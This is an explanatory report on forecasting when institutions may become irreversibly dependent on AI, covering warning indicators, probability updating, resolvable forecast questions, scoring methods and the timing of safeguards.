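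All seven indicators describe what AI systems do, but a society could become irreversibly dependent on AI that does none of these things. A warning system for dependence therefore has to track people and institutions instead. Analysts who use this method and list only signs of danger will eventually find some, a weakness that matters more for dependence than for missiles. For each indicator, the table below also includes a result that would count against growing dependence. "Early" means the indicator can change years before an institution would be unable to manage without AI.

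| Indicator | How often | Timing | Likely false alarm | Evidence against growing dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainees due to qualify per expert due to retire | Yearly | Early | A recession | Enough will qualify to staff a long outage |
| Trainees' exam scores without AI | Yearly | Early | A new syllabus | They match trainees taught without AI |
| Planted AI errors that staff correct | Quarterly | Early | Unrealistic errors | Staff correct as many while using AI more |
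| Time needed to read all AI output | Quarterly | Early | Staff check samples well | Reading time stays level as use grows |
| Long-term users' skill without AI | Yearly | Middle | A harder test | A comparison group changes equally |
| Time to relearn lost skill | Yearly | Middle | Practice without feedback | Skill returns within weeks every year |
| Work lost in AI outages | Every outage | Middle | People choose to wait | Losses stay level as use grows |
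| Cover for urgent work without AI | Yearly | Middle | A temporary staff shortage | Own staff can do all urgent work |
| Experts who did the job unaided this year | Yearly | Late | Poor records | The number holds steady |
| Cost of giving up AI | Yearly | Late | A long contract signed for a discount | Some institutions stop and manage well |

### How much a warning should change the estimate

Suppose 1,000 health services are alike, and 100 of them will pass the point of no return in relying on AI to read scans within ten years. Before we see any evidence, each service has a 10% chance of being one of the 100. Now suppose an indicator gives a warning in 70% of the services that will pass the point and in 20% of those that won't. That makes 70 true warnings and 180 false ones, so a service that gets a warning has a 70/250, or 28%, chance of being one of the 100.

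Odds make it easier to add more evidence. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9, and each independent warning multiplies the odds by 0.70/0.20, or 3.5. Two warnings give

(1/9) × 3.5 × 3.5 = 1.36

which is a probability of about 58%. If an indicator gives no warning, that is evidence too, and it multiplies the odds by 0.30/0.80, or 0.375.

Real indicators often share a cause. A recession can reduce both first-job hiring and the number of training places. Suppose that half the time a second indicator repeats the first, and otherwise it behaves independently. Once the first has given a warning, the second gives one in 85% of the true cases (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.70) and 60% of the false ones (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.20). The second warning then multiplies the odds by only 1.4.

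| Evidence | Chance of passing the point of no return |
|---|---|
| None yet | 10% |
| One warning | 28% |
| Two independent warnings | 58% |
| Two warnings, the second half copied from the first | 36% |
| One warning, and no warning from an independent indicator | 13% |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues count three or more indicators converging in one case as a sign of their second-highest level. Before applying a rule like that to dependence, analysts should check whether the indicators tend to give false alarms at the same time. If they do, three warnings may be only slightly stronger evidence than one.

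Nobody can yet measure the 70% and 20% for whole societies, but a health service could estimate them for its own departments. It could record an indicator in 40 departments and then run a withdrawal test in each. If the indicator had given a warning in seven of the ten departments that failed and six of the 30 that passed, the estimates would be 70% and 20%. With so few departments, the true rates could easily be 50% and 30%, in which case one warning would raise a 10% chance to only 16%. They could also be 85% and 12%, in which case the warning would raise it to 44%.

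When an event is rare, reducing false alarms matters more than reducing missed cases. If an indicator caught every true case but gave false alarms in 20% of the others, a positive reading would raise the estimated chance of the event from 10% to 36%. A positive reading would raise it to 61% if the indicator caught only 70% of true cases but gave false alarms in just 5% of the others.

### Questions that can be settled

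The five forecasting questions below each have a date, a source and a rule for deciding the answer. A question without these, such as "Will society become too dependent on AI?", is a poor one to forecast because people could argue about it forever. Some of the five are conditional, which means they count only if something else happens first.

- Will employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the US jobs most exposed to AI be at least 25% lower in December 2027 than if it had kept pace with other jobs since November 2022? The source is the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's payroll figures, as published by 31 March 2028. The gap grew from 15% to 19% in the 11 months to June 2026. At that pace it would reach about 25% on time, so a sensible starting forecast is close to 50%.

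- Will the US Census Bureau publish an estimate by 31 December 2028 of how much work businesses could do without AI? The answer is yes only if the Bureau asked businesses directly. Figures on how many use AI, or plan to, don't count.

- If a randomised trial follows at least 100 experienced doctors for a year or more and reports by 31 December 2029, will those given AI still find at least five percentage points fewer abnormalities than the others, eight weeks after losing it? Both groups must take the test without AI. The first such trial in a peer-reviewed journal decides the answer, and the question is void if none appears.

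- If ChatGPT is down worldwide for at least 24 hours in a row on working days before 31 December 2028, will the number of people active on GitHub fall by at least 10%? OpenAI's status page settles whether the outage counts. GitHub's public records settle the rest, by comparing the affected days with the same weekdays in the previous four weeks and leaving out accounts marked as bots. The question is void if GitHub is down too. After Italy's 2023 ban, one study found a 6.4% fall in coding activity and another found no clear change, so a 10% fall would suggest that dependence has grown.

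- If the Bank of England requires banks by the end of 2028 to rehearse ten working days without any general-purpose AI, will it report by the end of 2030 that at least one major bank could not make its urgent payments on time? The Bank's own publications settle both parts.

Conditional forecasts are easy to misread as causal claims. Forecasters might think failures more likely if the Bank of England requires the rehearsal than if it doesn't, even if the rehearsal doesn't cause them, because the Bank is more likely to require it when already worried.

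### Scoring what nobody may see

Forecasters commonly use the *Brier score*, which for a single question is

(forecast − result)²

where the result is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower is better. Someone who forecasts 70% scores 0.09 if the answer is yes and 0.49 if it is no, while someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time.

This works for the questions above but not for the point of no return itself. A society could pass that point without finding out, because nobody tries to go back. Useful forecasts can also score badly. For example, a forecaster might give an 80% chance of irreversible dependence, and the government might then prevent it by reopening training places. Forecasters can avoid this penalty by also giving a forecast that applies only if policy stays the same.

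When few outcomes can be observed, a lottery can decide which forecasts to score. Suppose forecasters estimate the chance that each of 200 hospital departments would fail a ten-day withdrawal test. The health service then draws ten departments at random, tests them, and scores only those forecasts. Nobody knows beforehand which ten will be drawn, so forecasters have a reason to take all 200 seriously. Because the draw is random, the average score on the ten is also an unbiased but rough estimate of the average on all 200.

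The tests will sometimes be wrong. If a test gives the wrong result for 10% of sound departments and 10% of dependent ones, and 30% of departments fail it, the true share of dependent departments is about

(0.30 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10 − 0.10) = 25%

For events decades away, organisers can score people on how well they predict the median forecast of a separate group of skilled forecasters. This gives quick feedback and discourages careless answers, but it also rewards any mistake that both groups share. Shared mistakes are especially likely in forecasts about dependence, because everyone relies on the same few studies.

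### How forecasters have done on AI

Most forecasters have expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, were among those who underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Someone who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to take six to 18 months would have done well. Todd's own projections from March 2025 were better than most but also too slow.

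Businesses, by contrast, at first overestimated how much their own use of AI would grow. According to TechInformed, a paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis compared firms' expectations with their actual use six months later. In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter, but it grew by 14%. Their later forecasts were much more accurate. The Federal Reserve (2026) reported that over 20% of firms expected to be using AI in the first half of 2026, and just over 21% were doing so by the second quarter.

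Dependence on AI won't necessarily arrive earlier than forecast just because AI's abilities did. A hospital becomes unable to manage without a better model only after purchases, retirements and changes to training, each of which happens at its own pace. Forecasters could reasonably bring forward their dates for what AI will be able to do, but estimate the timing of the later steps from records of how quickly institutions change.

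A government could use AI to help keep hundreds of forecasts up to date. But it should also keep a group of forecasters who work without AI, because forecasting is itself a skill people can lose.

### When to act

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma in controlling new technology. Changing course is easy early on, but nobody knows then what harm the technology will do. By the time the harm is clear, so much depends on the technology that change is slow and expensive. Dependence on AI fits this dilemma unusually well, because the harm is the difficulty of changing course.

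The probabilities above can help determine how long to wait before acting. In the example of 1,000 health services, 100 will become irreversibly dependent on AI if nobody acts. Suppose that this dependence costs a service $20 million, and that a safeguard, such as regular unaided practice and extra training places, always prevents it. Each service has two independent indicators of the kind described earlier.

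| When services act | Services that act | Cases missed | Total cost if the safeguard costs $1 million | Total cost if it costs $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 1,000 | 0 | $1,000 million | $5,000 million |
| After either warning | 415 | 9 | $595 million | $2,255 million |
| Only after both warnings | 85 | 51 | $1,105 million | $1,445 million |
| Never | 0 | 100 | $2,000 million | $2,000 million |

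Services should act on either warning if the safeguard is cheap, but wait for both if it is expensive. Acting is worthwhile when the probability of irreversible dependence exceeds the cost of the safeguard divided by the loss it would prevent. This threshold is 5% for the cheap safeguard and 25% for the expensive one. If the safeguards work only half the time, both thresholds double.

The table does not include any cost of waiting. If the safeguard costs $1 million now but $8 million by the time both warnings have appeared, waiting for both brings the total cost to $1,700 million, almost three times the total for acting when either one appears.

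The totals don't show that 324 of the 415 services that act on either warning were never in danger. Managers who don't expect this many false alarms may decide after a few that the system is useless, and ignore the next warning. A false alarm can also harm patients if a hospital responds by having doctors read scans unaided and they miss tumours the AI would have found. Reading the scans again with AI would reduce that risk, at extra cost.

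Collingridge's answer was to prefer choices that are easy to correct. For AI, several such steps cost little and make sense even if the chance of irreversible dependence is only 10%. A hospital can test its doctors before it installs an AI system, negotiate a right to cancel, and keep a few teachers who still work without AI. At the first warning, it can then run a withdrawal test instead of starting an expensive programme, and use the result to decide whether to spend more.

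The latest safe date to act is the date when the institution would fail minus the time a repair takes. For example, the profession of 1,000 experts that halves its intake needs 700 to keep essential services going in an outage, and it will fall to that number in year 28. Because new experts take ten years to train, it has to restore its intake by year 18, when it still has about 867 experts and appears to have plenty to spare.
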